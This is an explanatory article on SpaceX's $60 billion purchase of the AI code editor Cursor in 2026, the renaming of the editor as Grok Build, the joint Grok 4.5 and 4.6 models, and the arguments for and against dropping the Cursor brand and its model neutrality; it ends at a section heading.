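# The end of the Cursor brand and the integration of its staff into SpaceX

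## Cursor, its buyer and the $60 billion deal

Cursor is the former name of an AI code editor and of the San Francisco company that makes it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, a week after Cursor's workers heard that the brand would probably be dropped. On 30 November the editor was renamed Grok Build, after SpaceX's Grok AI models, but it kept the underlying agent software that had made it popular, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

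### From completing lines to running agents

Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Cursor in 2022. The company's legal name is Anysphere, Inc., but almost everyone called it by the name of its product, a code editor released in 2023. The company built the editor from a copy of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and added functions that rely on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and code.

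Early versions of Cursor answered questions about the code in a chat panel and predicted the next few lines while a programmer typed. In later versions, a programmer could describe a bug in ordinary English and leave the repair to a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks over many steps, editing files and running commands. From October 2025, users could run several agents at once, each on its own copy of the project or on a remote machine. They start and supervise these agents in the editor's Agents Window.

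The model only receives and returns text. The agent harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and instructions and runs its steps. If a user asks for a fix to a broken login page, the harness sends the model the request, some of the project's files and a list of permitted actions. The model returns an action, such as opening another file. The harness opens that file, sends back the contents and receives the next action, repeating this until the job is finished. A single request can trigger dozens of calls to the model, and each call costs money.

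A harness can work with more than one model, and Cursor made this a selling point. Its users could choose third-party models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Offering competing companies' models without favouring one maker is called model neutrality. Cursor's neutrality was limited even before the sale, since it also sold its own model, Composer. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on top of Kimi 2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and acknowledged this only after users had noticed.

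### The buyer and its changing names

SpaceX had owned the AI developer xAI for only six months when it took over Cursor. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it released the Grok chatbot that November. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, before SpaceX's stock market listing. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms. Other reports valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

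Reports differ on when xAI became SpaceXAI, mostly because the change took two months. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and would "just be SpaceXAI". According to Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026), xAI's website already carried a statement under the new name that day. The unit's account on X changed its name only on 6 July, which Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) gives as the date of the formal announcement. Some later texts also use the new name for earlier events. Cursor's announcement of the completed sale, for instance, gives SpaceXAI as its partner in April, when the unit was still called xAI.

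The name SpaceXAI lasted three months. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would refer to "super" rather than artificial intelligence. A user on X then asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and on 4 October Musk agreed. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported that he gave no timetable and that the unit's account had not yet changed its name. On 10 October Musk posted a screenshot of the account under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026), a short notice in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The legal terms changed later that month. Based on the official account names, which give the clearest dates, the unit was xAI until 6 July 2026, SpaceXAI until 10 October and SpaceXSI from then on.

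The Grok name spread from the models and the chatbot to other products. In May 2026 xAI launched a coding agent called Grok Build, which ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. ProPakistani (2026) described an early test version, open only to SuperGrok Heavy subscribers, that could draw up a plan for the user to approve and split a large job among several agents working in parallel. Since 30 November "Grok Build" has also been the name of the former Cursor editor. Cursor's staff developed Grok Bot, a general-purpose agent for office work, under the code name Sand. It came out under the Grok brand shortly before the sale closed.

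SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, in the largest initial public offering to date. The offer price of $135 a share valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, and the shares closed their first day at $161. Paying $60 billion in new shares would therefore dilute existing shareholders by only a few per cent.

### From option to ownership

The deal began on 21 April 2026 as a partnership to train AI models. According to w.media's *SpaceX exercises option to acquire Cursor for US$ 60 billion* (2026), SpaceX could either pay $10 billion for the joint work or buy Cursor for $60 billion. This set a price for Cursor almost four months before the sale closed, without committing SpaceX to buy it.

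SpaceX committed to the deal on 16 June, four days after the listing. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, took the terms from SpaceX's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. A SpaceX subsidiary, X67 Inc., would merge into Cursor, which would survive as a company wholly owned by SpaceX. This structure did not require a new name for the product or the break-up of its staff, which were decisions for the new owner.

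SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares. The agreement fixed the value of the payment at $60 billion and based the number of shares on their average price over the seven trading days before closing. A fall in that average from $150 to $120, for example, would raise the number from 400 million to 500 million. This protected Cursor's owners against a fall in SpaceX's share price before closing, but not afterwards. The holders of Cursor's outstanding shares received about 389 million SpaceX shares.

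Employees also had a stake in the deal, because technology companies pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or are earned, in stages over several years. At the closing, vested share units became SpaceX shares, while unvested units and options became equivalent SpaceX awards that staff still had to earn. Some employment terms provide for accelerated vesting, which gives employees their shares earlier than scheduled, for example if the new owner dismisses them after a takeover.

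Asianet Newsable reported that SpaceX would owe a $10 billion break-up fee if the deal fell through. This is doubtful because the April agreement set the same sum for the joint work, and the report may describe that older alternative rather than a new penalty.

SpaceX expected to close the deal in the third quarter, subject to regulatory approval. The two companies released products together before then. In July SpaceXAI and its "soon-to-be subsidiary" introduced the model Grok 4.5, as Peers wrote in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, and Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. The sale closed two days later. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) emphasized its new access to what it called the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and said it could offer customers more capable models at lower cost.

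### Why Cursor sold

Judged by its sales, Cursor hardly looked like a company that needed a buyer.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | – |
| June 2025 | $500 million | $9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $3 billion | – |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | $60 billion (SpaceX's price) |

Annualised revenue extrapolates a recent short period to a full year, so $4 billion means that Cursor was taking in roughly $330 million a month, not that it had earned $4 billion over the previous twelve months. Even so, the annualised figure exceeds the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI unit, which includes the social network X and took in $3.2 billion.

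The June figure comes from The Information, a technology news site. Citing unnamed people, the site also reported that Cursor had tried to raise money on its own a few weeks before the April agreement, and that some investors held back. Cursor's gross margin was negative at the time, according to the report, and the company expected to need billions of dollars more for computing by the end of the year. 董's *马斯克坦承Grok落后，收购Cursor只为追赶AI对手* summarises the report in Chinese.

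Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, before salaries, marketing or research. For a product like Cursor, much of that direct cost is the price of running models. Take a subscriber who pays $20 a month, the price of Cursor's Pro plan in 2025, and suppose that this subscriber's requests cost the company $23. The company loses $3, a gross margin of minus 15 per cent. With 1,000 such subscribers it takes in $20,000 a month and loses $3,000. With 100,000 it takes in $2 million and loses $300,000. Revenue has grown a hundredfold and so has the loss. (The $23 is invented; the mechanism is not.)

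Ordinary software companies can often become profitable by growing, because each new customer costs them very little and their fixed costs are spread over more customers. A company that loses money on each customer can't do this, so it has to charge more or make each request cheaper. At an annualised revenue of $3 billion, which Cursor had reached by May, every ten percentage points of negative margin would mean a loss of $300 million a year.

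Cursor had already tried charging by use. In July 2025 it replaced the 500 requests in its $20 plan with an allowance based on how much computing a customer used. Users objected to unexpected charges, and the company apologised and gave refunds. The other option was to make requests cheaper. A model of its own could help, but Cursor could not afford the large amount of computing needed to train one, which SpaceX had. If SpaceX could cut the cost of serving the subscriber in the example from $23 to $16, the $20 fee would leave a margin of 20 per cent.

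This explanation relies heavily on unnamed sources, though it fits the emphasis Cursor itself put on computing when the sale closed. The negative margin dates from the spring and the $4 billion from June, so they do not establish that Cursor was still losing money on each sale by the summer. Some investors hesitated, but others may have been willing to invest. Cursor may have needed the money, but SpaceX's offer was also very good. According to press reports early in 2026, Cursor was discussing a round of about $2 billion at a valuation of roughly $50 billion. SpaceX offered more than that valuation for the whole company, and even if it had decided not to buy, the $10 billion for joint work would have been five times the amount Cursor was discussing raising.

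Competition from its own suppliers gave Cursor another reason to seek a stronger position. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models to Cursor while selling their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Truell, the chief executive, had told employees that the company must expand beyond programming tools or risk losing its business to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 董's summary of The Information's report. Joining SpaceX gave Cursor computing power and a partner in training models. It also put Cursor under the same owner as Grok, a direct rival of the models that many Cursor customers were paying to use.

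## How the Cursor name was withdrawn, August to December 2026

Buying Cursor would leave SpaceX with two brands for AI software. On 6 August, eight days before the sale closed, Cursor's employees heard that Grok would probably replace the Cursor brand. Customers saw the first sign of the change on 11 August, but the editor kept its name until 30 November.

### The staff meeting of 6 August

Most of what outsiders know about the meeting comes from unnamed people who spoke to Grace Kay of The Information. They said Cursor told its staff that the sale could close by the end of the following week, and that the Cursor name would probably disappear from new products in the coming months. For example, they said Sand, the office agent Cursor was developing, might be released as Grok Bot.

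One person told Kay that Cursor had no immediate plans to rename existing tools such as its editor. *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026), a summary on the payments news site PYMNTS, repeats this but leaves out the words "for new products", so the phase-out seems to cover the whole brand eventually.

According to the summary, employees then asked why their work should carry Grok's branding, when Truell had told them earlier in the year that SpaceXAI valued the Cursor brand. Several people supported the main claim, that new products would lose the Cursor name, but only one said that existing tools would keep it. Only one source said that the branding decisions could still change and that SpaceX might choose another name altogether.

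The meeting took place on Thursday 6 August. Kay places it on a Thursday, and PYMNTS places it the day before Kay's report, which came out on Friday 7 August. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 retold the report at 12:39 on 8 August, Beijing time, when it was still Friday evening in San Francisco. PYMNTS dates the report to "Friday (Aug. 9)", but 9 August 2026 was a Sunday. PYMNTS published its own article that day, which may explain the error.

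That retelling, 新智元's *Cursor，即将彻底消失* ("Cursor is about to disappear completely", 2026), went further than Kay had. Her sources thought Sand could become Grok Bot. 新智元 treated it as certain that Sand would not be called Cursor, and said the Cursor name might not survive the autumn.

### Grok Bot, 11 August

Five days after the meeting, Sand was released as Grok Bot. A user describes a task in a chat, and the agent carries it out on its own computer in the cloud. According to *Introducing Grok Bot*, a post on Cursor's user forum, that computer has a browser, a file system and a terminal. It keeps the agent's files and logins, so work can continue after the user shuts their laptop. The agent connects directly to services that offer a software interface. For others, it operates the website or program through the screen, as a person would. It asks the user when something needs approval.

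Several of these agents can work side by side and hand tasks to one another. An early tester made one agent a chief of staff and put the others in a shared thread, where they passed work around and escalated only the items that needed a decision. According to MacRumors' *Grok Bot Brings Always-On AI Agents to macOS and iOS* (2026), SpaceXAI had not explained how the agents signed in to websites.

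xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the launch post on the AI unit's website, said that the product began as an internal prototype that then "took off across the company", with teams using it for sales, marketing campaigns and office operations. The post did not make clear which company this was, but the evidence that it was Cursor is strong. Kay's sources had described Sand as Cursor's agent, and Cursor announced the launch on its own forum in nearly the same words as SpaceXAI. Apple's App Store still listed Cursor as the app's developer, and the app's download servers were still Cursor's. A few days later, 新智元's *刚刚，Cursor彻底消失* (2026) reported that installation, login, billing and most of the documentation also ran through Cursor.

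A subscriber thus installed a product called Grok Bot and paid for it through Cursor. According to the KNTS article *Grok Bot brings always-on AI agents to your Mac and iPhone*, the early version came only with Grok and Cursor plans costing between $120 and $300 a month. KNTS called it the first big product of the partnership. The jointly developed model Grok 4.5 had come out a month earlier, but its series had always had the Grok name. Grok Bot was the first product built at Cursor to be released under the Grok brand, three days before SpaceX took ownership of Cursor.

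### The announcement of 14 August

The sale closed on Friday 14 August, the earliest date Kay's sources had mentioned. The launch of Grok Bot had already matched her report, so two of its details had proved correct within eight days. This is a good reason to trust her account of the rest of the meeting.

Cursor marked the closing with a post of a few short paragraphs. The post promised computing power and stronger, cheaper models, but it made few other commitments that customers could hold the company to and gave no prices or dates. The only evidence it offered for the promise was Grok 4.6, which had come out two days earlier.

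After describing the computing capacity that SpaceX was building, the company wrote that Cursor would be "one place where that intelligence becomes useful". A customer could find this reassuring, since it assumes that Cursor will continue to exist. But it also makes Cursor one of several outlets for SpaceX's intelligence. Cursor had grown by giving programmers access to models from many companies, which the sentence leaves out. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* called the wording "deliberately narrow". The wording does not commit SpaceX to the Cursor name either, since SpaceX could call the same place something else.

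Near the end, Cursor wrote that the larger ambition would go together with "keeping the work familiar", by which it meant keeping its purpose of helping people with ambitious ideas spend less time writing code. Cursor also wrote that it had progressed from completing lines of code to building "AI teammates", and linked those words to the Grok Bot page on SpaceXAI's website. It thus claimed Grok Bot as its own achievement without naming it.

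The post does not mention the staff, third-party models or the future of the brand. The Next Web noted that it also contained no financial figures and no change of leadership. Short announcements leave out a great deal, and not every omission implies a hidden plan. The omission of the brand is more notable because Cursor had discussed it with the whole staff eight days earlier, and the press had reported the discussion. The post neither confirmed nor denied those reports for customers who had read them.

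Cursor was a little more specific on X the same day. In a message reproduced in traeai's *Cursor is now part of @SpaceX* (2026), it announced that its staff would join the SpaceXAI team to "help make Grok the world's most useful AI" and would improve Grok Build, Grok Bot, Grok API, Cursor "and more". So Cursor and Grok Build were still separate products at the closing. Cursor was listed last of the four, though the order is weak evidence for any conclusion.

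Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The title of 新智元's article of 15 August means "Just now, Cursor completely disappeared". This was premature, since the article itself quotes a Cursor product list that still includes Cursor. The Next Web pointed out that Cursor was keeping its name and blog and still making its own acquisitions. On 13 August, a day before the closing, Cursor had announced that a company called Firetiger was joining it. The Next Web added that none of this was "a guarantee about next year", and the name was withdrawn before the end of 2026.

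### The autumn under the old name

For three and a half months after the closing, the editor and its new features still carried the Cursor name. On 11 September AlternativeTo, a website that compares software, reported on "Cursor Projects", a feature for long-running coding tasks. On 13 October it reported a new subscription that combined Grok, Cursor and X Premium, the paid version of the social network, and on 27 October an addition to Cursor that lets agents operate other programs. SpaceXAI had changed its own name to SpaceXSI by 13 October.

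This was consistent with what staff had heard in August. Cursor had said only that new products would lose the name, and a new function in the editor is not really a new product. But the old brand still appeared in new announcements less than five weeks before its end. The public record does not show whether SpaceXSI had yet to settle on a date or was waiting until it had a new version of the editor to present.

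### The renaming of 30 November

On Monday 30 November, SpaceXSI announced that it was uniting its coding products under the name Grok Build. According to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026), the Cursor desktop app became the Grok Build desktop app. The terminal tool already called Grok Build became its companion. SpaceXSI introduced the new name along with a rewritten version of the software.

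The merger gave Cursor's editor, an established product with a large business behind it, the name of a smaller one, Grok Build. Grok Build was a terminal tool that had been on the market only since May, and xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* presented it as an early beta. The terminal tool kept its own interface but now runs on Cursor's agent harness, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) explains. It also gained support for models from Anthropic and Google and for several open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

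The AI unit now sells most of its products under the Grok name, including the models, the chatbot, both versions of Grok Build, Grok Bot, and Grok API, which lets outside programmers build the models into their own software. Cursor had announced Origin under its own brand earlier in the year, but by 30 November it was called Grok Origin. It is a Git platform, a service that stores a project's code and the record of every change, and its developers designed it for AI agents as well as people. The Decoder reported that they had tested it with thousands of simulated agents reading from and writing to the same project at once, and that they planned a wide release for the autumn.

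The Cursor logo stayed, according to Faisal, who gave no reason. A plausible one is that a familiar icon helps existing users find a renamed program.

Users of Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, can call on the coding agent by typing its name in a message. From 7 December they must type @Build instead of @Cursor. As of 5 December the old name still works there, although the product has already been renamed. Automated jobs that start the agent from the command line or through its programming interface will continue to work without changes, so companies will not need to find and edit old scripts.

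### The August warning and the outcome

| What staff heard on 6 August, according to The Information | What happened | Days after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| The sale could close by the end of the following week | It closed on 14 August | 8 |
| Sand could become Grok Bot | It came out under that name on 11 August | 5 |
| New products would probably lose the Cursor name in the coming months | Grok Bot was the first to do so | 5 |
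| Existing tools would not change their names immediately | The editor became Grok Build on 30 November | 116 |
| SpaceX might change its mind or choose a new name | It used the Grok name | – |

Everything staff were told about new products soon came true. The statement about existing tools was also accurate, but only because it included the word "immediately". An employee who took it to mean that the editor was safe would have been wrong within four months. PYMNTS left out the limit to new products, which made its account of the meeting slightly less exact but a better forecast. 新智元 also gave a better forecast when it guessed autumn, which ends on 30 November in the meteorological calendar.

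It is less clear whether the managers already knew in August that the editor would be renamed too. They may have had a complete plan and told staff only about the part that was about to happen, or they may have started with new products and extended the plan once the company was selling two coding tools with overlapping functions. The source's statement that the decision could change makes the second account a little more likely, but it came from one unnamed person, speaking before the sale had closed.

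SpaceXSI still uses the Cursor name in its web address, cursor.com, and in parts of the documentation. The address is awkward to change because other sites link to it and programs may depend on it. The legal entity is still called Anysphere, Inc. It never shared the product's name, so SpaceX had no reason to change it during the renaming.

Users may also keep using the Cursor name. In *Már nevében sem létezik tovább a Cursor*, an article on the Hungarian technology site HWSW, Koi (2026) compared the change with Musk's renaming of Twitter, which a large share of users still do not call X. Musk renamed Twitter about nine months after buying it, compared with three and a half months for Cursor.

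## The case for one brand and one organisation

Elon Musk first addressed Cursor's staff, by then more than a thousand people, in a company-wide video meeting on 14 August, the day the sale closed. Outsiders know of the speech only through five unnamed people, whose account The Information published ten days later in *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

### Musk's reasons

According to these people, Musk told the meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he "wasn't used to losing". He said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries, while Grok did not lead its own and urgently needed to catch up. He praised Anthropic as the company in front. According to 董's summary of the report, Musk also promised that SpaceX would keep building the industry's strongest reserve of computing power.

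The admission about Grok is easy to believe because Musk had made a similar one in public. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, recalls that Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", and that Bloomberg found that xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude to write code. Pearl is less convinced by the comparison with Musk's other companies, since Tesla ranks between tenth and twelfth in US car sales.

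Musk's other reason was reportedly that AI models would eventually become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build the technology before other companies did. This assumes that whoever builds such a system first can still influence how it behaves, since otherwise it wouldn't matter who did. As Pearl points out, someone who shares Musk's fear but doesn't trust him would find the plan alarming. The argument is also one for speed, so it favours absorbing Cursor only if a merged company works faster than two partners.

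### Truell's reasons

Truell warned employees that OpenAI or Anthropic could take away the business of a company that sold only programming tools, which would threaten Cursor's survival. Both rivals had other products to sell, so they could afford to offer coding tools cheaply for a while, whereas Cursor had little else to rely on.

Cursor had started to widen its product range before the sale. Two people familiar with Sand, its office agent, told The Information that work on it began after Cursor started leasing computing power from SpaceX's AI unit in April. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Sand*, dates the first internal tests to late June and describes an agent for answering emails, handling spreadsheets and organising documents, the company's first product for ordinary office workers. For Origin, its service for storing code, Cursor hired engineers from GitHub and bought Graphite, a start-up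 that made code-review software. According to 董, some Cursor staff resisted moving their work from GitHub to Origin.

Cursor could thus start new products without a new owner, though Sand needed SpaceX's computers. Truell's argument gives some support to the Grok name, because Grok was already a chatbot for the general public. Programmers knew Cursor, but the name meant little to a sales department choosing an email assistant.

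### What the argument needs

Neither man is on record with a complete argument for dropping the Cursor name. Their remarks and the companies' announcements suggest one with three premises:

- The best coding products join a model, the computing power behind it and the editor in which people use it.
- Separate teams and names slow that joining.
- Two coding products from one owner confuse buyers.

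The main arguments for joining the model, computing power and editor are feedback from users and lower costs. An editor produces records of what programmers ask for and where the model fails. A company that owns both the editor and the model can train the next model on those records and fit it to its own harness. It also pays only what the model costs to run, while an independent editor pays a supplier's price. The market research firm IDC (2026) saw the market moving towards tighter integration of models and harnesses after OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor. tbreak (2026) describes three "vertically integrated stacks": SpaceXAI with Cursor, OpenAI with Codex, and Anthropic with Claude Code.

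This justifies absorption only if the gain from a better fit and lower costs exceeds the loss if customers can no longer count on getting rival models. That loss could be large, because Cursor reached $4 billion in annualised revenue while relying heavily on other companies' models. SpaceX also shared its computing power with rivals. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity that it was leasing to Anthropic and Google, and might later have to choose between the two uses.

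The argument that separation slows integration is stronger for the organisation than for the brand. Separate teams have to negotiate over data, chips and priorities, and a common manager can settle such questions quickly. In the week after the closing, Cursor's staff moved to SpaceXAI's Slack workspace, and managers began assigning them to SpaceXAI's teams. It is less clear how a separate product name could slow anybody down. It could do so indirectly if each brand kept its own launches, sales staff and plans, but the delay would then come from duplicated work, which SpaceX could have ended while keeping both names.

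After 14 August, SpaceX owned two coding agents running the same Grok models, but they had different purposes, since one was a full editor and the other a terminal tool. No published survey shows that buyers hesitated or chose wrongly because of the names, and sales show no sign of confusion either. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, cites a SpaceX filing in which Cursor contributed $608 million in revenue between the closing and the end of September. That is an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, more than the June figure, and Cursor earned it under the old name. The joint subscription of October also made buying simpler without changing any names.

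SpaceX could have addressed any confusion among buyers by calling both tools Cursor. Choosing Grok makes sense if SpaceX wants each product to advertise the others. 凤凰网 sees the merger of the brands as part of linking computing power, models and applications. A satisfied user of one product is more likely to notice another with the same name, but a user who dislikes the chatbot now sees its name in the code editor.

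### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The best evidence for joining the two companies' work is the pair of models they trained together before the deal closed. One of them, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some parts of its network for each piece of text and costs less to run than its full size would suggest. SpaceXAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

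Cursor contributed data that few other companies had. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training data included trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) recording how programmers and agents worked with code and software tools. The developers added scientific problems, research papers and office work because they wanted a broader model than Cursor's Composer 2.5.

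They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. They needed problems that even the best models failed, since a model learns nothing from tasks it already solves. An engineer specified each problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built, tested and refined a practice environment for each problem. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

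An earlier copy of Cursor's own code had got into the training data by mistake, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, the company's coding test. Cursor left that test out of the July announcement and said it had removed the code from the training data for future models.

Musk called Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model", referring to Anthropic's Opus family. It beat Opus 4.8 on several tests but, as Axios noted, it did not beat the newest and largest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer Osmani found it good for fast, cheap, low-stakes work, and wanted SpaceXAI to publish more about its safety.

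Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. The developers first gave it a longer supplementary training run on selected engineering data and on text written by other models. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample prompts with ready-made answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Grok 4.5 produced the new examples, each a full record of an agent working through a task, and other models filtered out the bad ones. A final round of reinforcement learning covered office work, general programming and specialised tasks such as computer-aided design. The examples came from several agent harnesses, so the developers were not fitting the model only to Cursor's harness.

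The table gives scores from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at their highest settings.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (nine tests combined) | 56 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| CursorBench 3.2 (coding) | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (coding) | 56.6% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
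| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 54% | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (work in the terminal) | 15.7% | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 12.9% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

In five weeks the partners had caught up with OpenAI's model on the combined index and come within a point of Anthropic's. They were still well behind on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Opus 5, which tbreak places ahead of Grok 4.6 on the index.

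Price was the other attraction. Both Grok models cost $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. If an agent read a million tokens and wrote 200,000 while fixing a program, the job would cost $3.20 with Grok 4.5 at July's list prices, compared with $10 with Opus 4.8, $11 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.20 with OpenAI's small model Luna. Real costs also depend on how many tokens each model needs, and SpaceXAI said that Grok 4.5 could solve a task in half as many steps, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026).

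These scores are now out of date. SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7 on 21 September, and by then some of the tests had harder versions. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.6 scores 40.4 per cent on CursorBench 4.0, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had beaten in August, and more than 11 points below Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scores 20.3 per cent, against 57.9 for Fable 5.1. Grok 4.6 did better on GDPval, a test of professional office work, with 1,605 points to 1,542 for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Grok's price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol had also narrowed, because OpenAI had cut Sol's prices to $4 and $20. The job in the example would now cost $8 with Sol and $20 with Fable 5.1.

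### Cooperation or absorption

In its announcement of the completed sale, Cursor called Grok 4.6 "an early look at what we can now build together". The word "now" is misleading, because both joint models came out before the sale closed, when the companies and their brands were still separate. The models are direct evidence that cooperation worked, but much weaker evidence that SpaceX had to absorb Cursor.

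Supporters of absorption can reasonably reply that the prospect of common ownership may have made the cooperation possible. SpaceX had committed itself to buying Cursor three weeks before Grok 4.5 came out, and a company that expected to stay independent would have thought hard before letting the maker of a competing coding agent train on trillions of tokens of its data. But the April agreement had let SpaceX pay for the joint work without buying Cursor, so both sides had at least considered working together without a merger. The reply also justifies only common ownership, since SpaceX could have owned Cursor and left its name and teams alone.

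A fairer test of absorption is Grok 4.7, the first model released after the closing. It has a larger base model than Grok 4.6, and its developers trained it to work with Grok Bot's harness, the kind of integration to be expected if the argument is right. It scored 46.3 per cent on CursorBench 4.0, up almost six points. Musk had forecast that it would surpass all existing models, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on legal work and electrical engineering, but trailed it by more than five points on CursorBench and about twenty on Terminal-Bench.

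Releases didn't speed up either. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6. A larger model takes longer to train, so the longer gap doesn't show that the merger slowed the work. Grok 4.7 was released only 38 days after the merger closed, so much of the work on it probably came before the merger. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* still described the model as trained "jointly with SpaceXAI", and customers used it in an editor still called Cursor.

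The clearest result of the merger is the harness that the editor and the terminal tool have shared since 30 November. SpaceXSI's engineers can now make an improvement once instead of twice. Two independent companies would have had little reason to give their competing agents the same core, so the shared harness counts in favour of common ownership and probably of merging the teams. SpaceXSI announced the harness together with the new name, but the harness would run just as well under two names.

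## The case for keeping Cursor's name and independence

The employees who questioned the Grok name at the 6 August meeting had heard a different message from Truell earlier in the year. He had told them that SpaceX's AI unit saw two important assets in Cursor, its brand and its relationships with business customers, according to PYMNTS' summary of a report by The Information, which relies on unnamed people. That did not amount to a promise to keep the brand, but the two assets are hard to separate because the customers chose a product called Cursor. 新智元 put their number at 50,000 businesses and more than a million paying users.

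Neither PYMNTS nor 新智元 reports the employees' reasons. Developers and commentators outside the company made fuller arguments. They doubted that SpaceX would treat rival models fairly and pointed to Grok's poor standing with companies. After July 2026, some also no longer trusted the makers of Grok Build with their code.

### A neutral tool with an interested owner

On 9 July the developer's blog heyuan110 (2026) argued that the editor itself had never protected Cursor from competitors, since copies of Visual Studio Code are easy to find. It called model neutrality the "real casualty" of the deal. 新智元 thought neutrality was the main reason many teams preferred Cursor to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

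A team with a neutral tool can use a cheap model for routine edits and an expensive one for a difficult bug. When a better model comes out, the team can switch to it without buying another tool. It can also place some trust in the tool's default settings, because a vendor that earns about the same from every model has little reason to promote a poor one.

SpaceX has a reason to favour Grok, and it can do so without removing any rival model. It can make Grok the default, send more requests to Grok in the automatic mode that picks a model for the user, or include more Grok use in a subscription. Customers would struggle to prove favouritism, since a cheap and fast model might deserve to be the default anyway.

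Some users already saw signs of it while the editor was still called Cursor. In *Cursor AI seems to be performing a little worse*, a thread on the company's forum, one programmer wrote that Grok had become "the de facto standard" and seemed to make more mistakes in Rust. Another had noticed Python syntax errors when using the automatic mode. Both admitted they were guessing. In August, a customer who had prepaid for a year of Cursor's Ultra plan complained about the bundles in *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid*. Subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, at $300 a month, got Ultra free, but Ultra customers did not get Grok Build. The complaint was about price, not the name, but it shows SpaceXAI using Cursor to make a Grok subscription more attractive.

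Cursor already had a conflict of interest through its own model, Composer. That conflict was smaller because Composer was a cheaper alternative to the leading models, whereas Musk wants Grok to beat them.

As of early December, Cursor still offers models from Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's on a temporary extension, according to AlternativeTo. Patrick Auld's blog post *xAI Cursor*, written when SpaceX held only an option to buy, had advised programmers to learn rival tools or expect to be left with only Composer and Grok. 新智元 expected the real test to come six to twelve months after August, between February and August 2027.

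Business customers could partly protect themselves with change-of-control clauses, which let a customer renegotiate or leave if a supplier gets a new owner. According to daily.dev's summary of an InfoWorld article, analysts told heads of IT to demand these clauses as early as the option stage. The analysts were also worried about Cursor's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic not to retain customers' data.

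The renaming revived the argument. On 1 December the investment writer Omor Ibne Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, wrote that developers who had chosen Cursor for its neutrality could see the Grok name as a sign of lock-in. Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice. His statement of intent leaves open which model the software will recommend.

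### Grok's reputation among buyers

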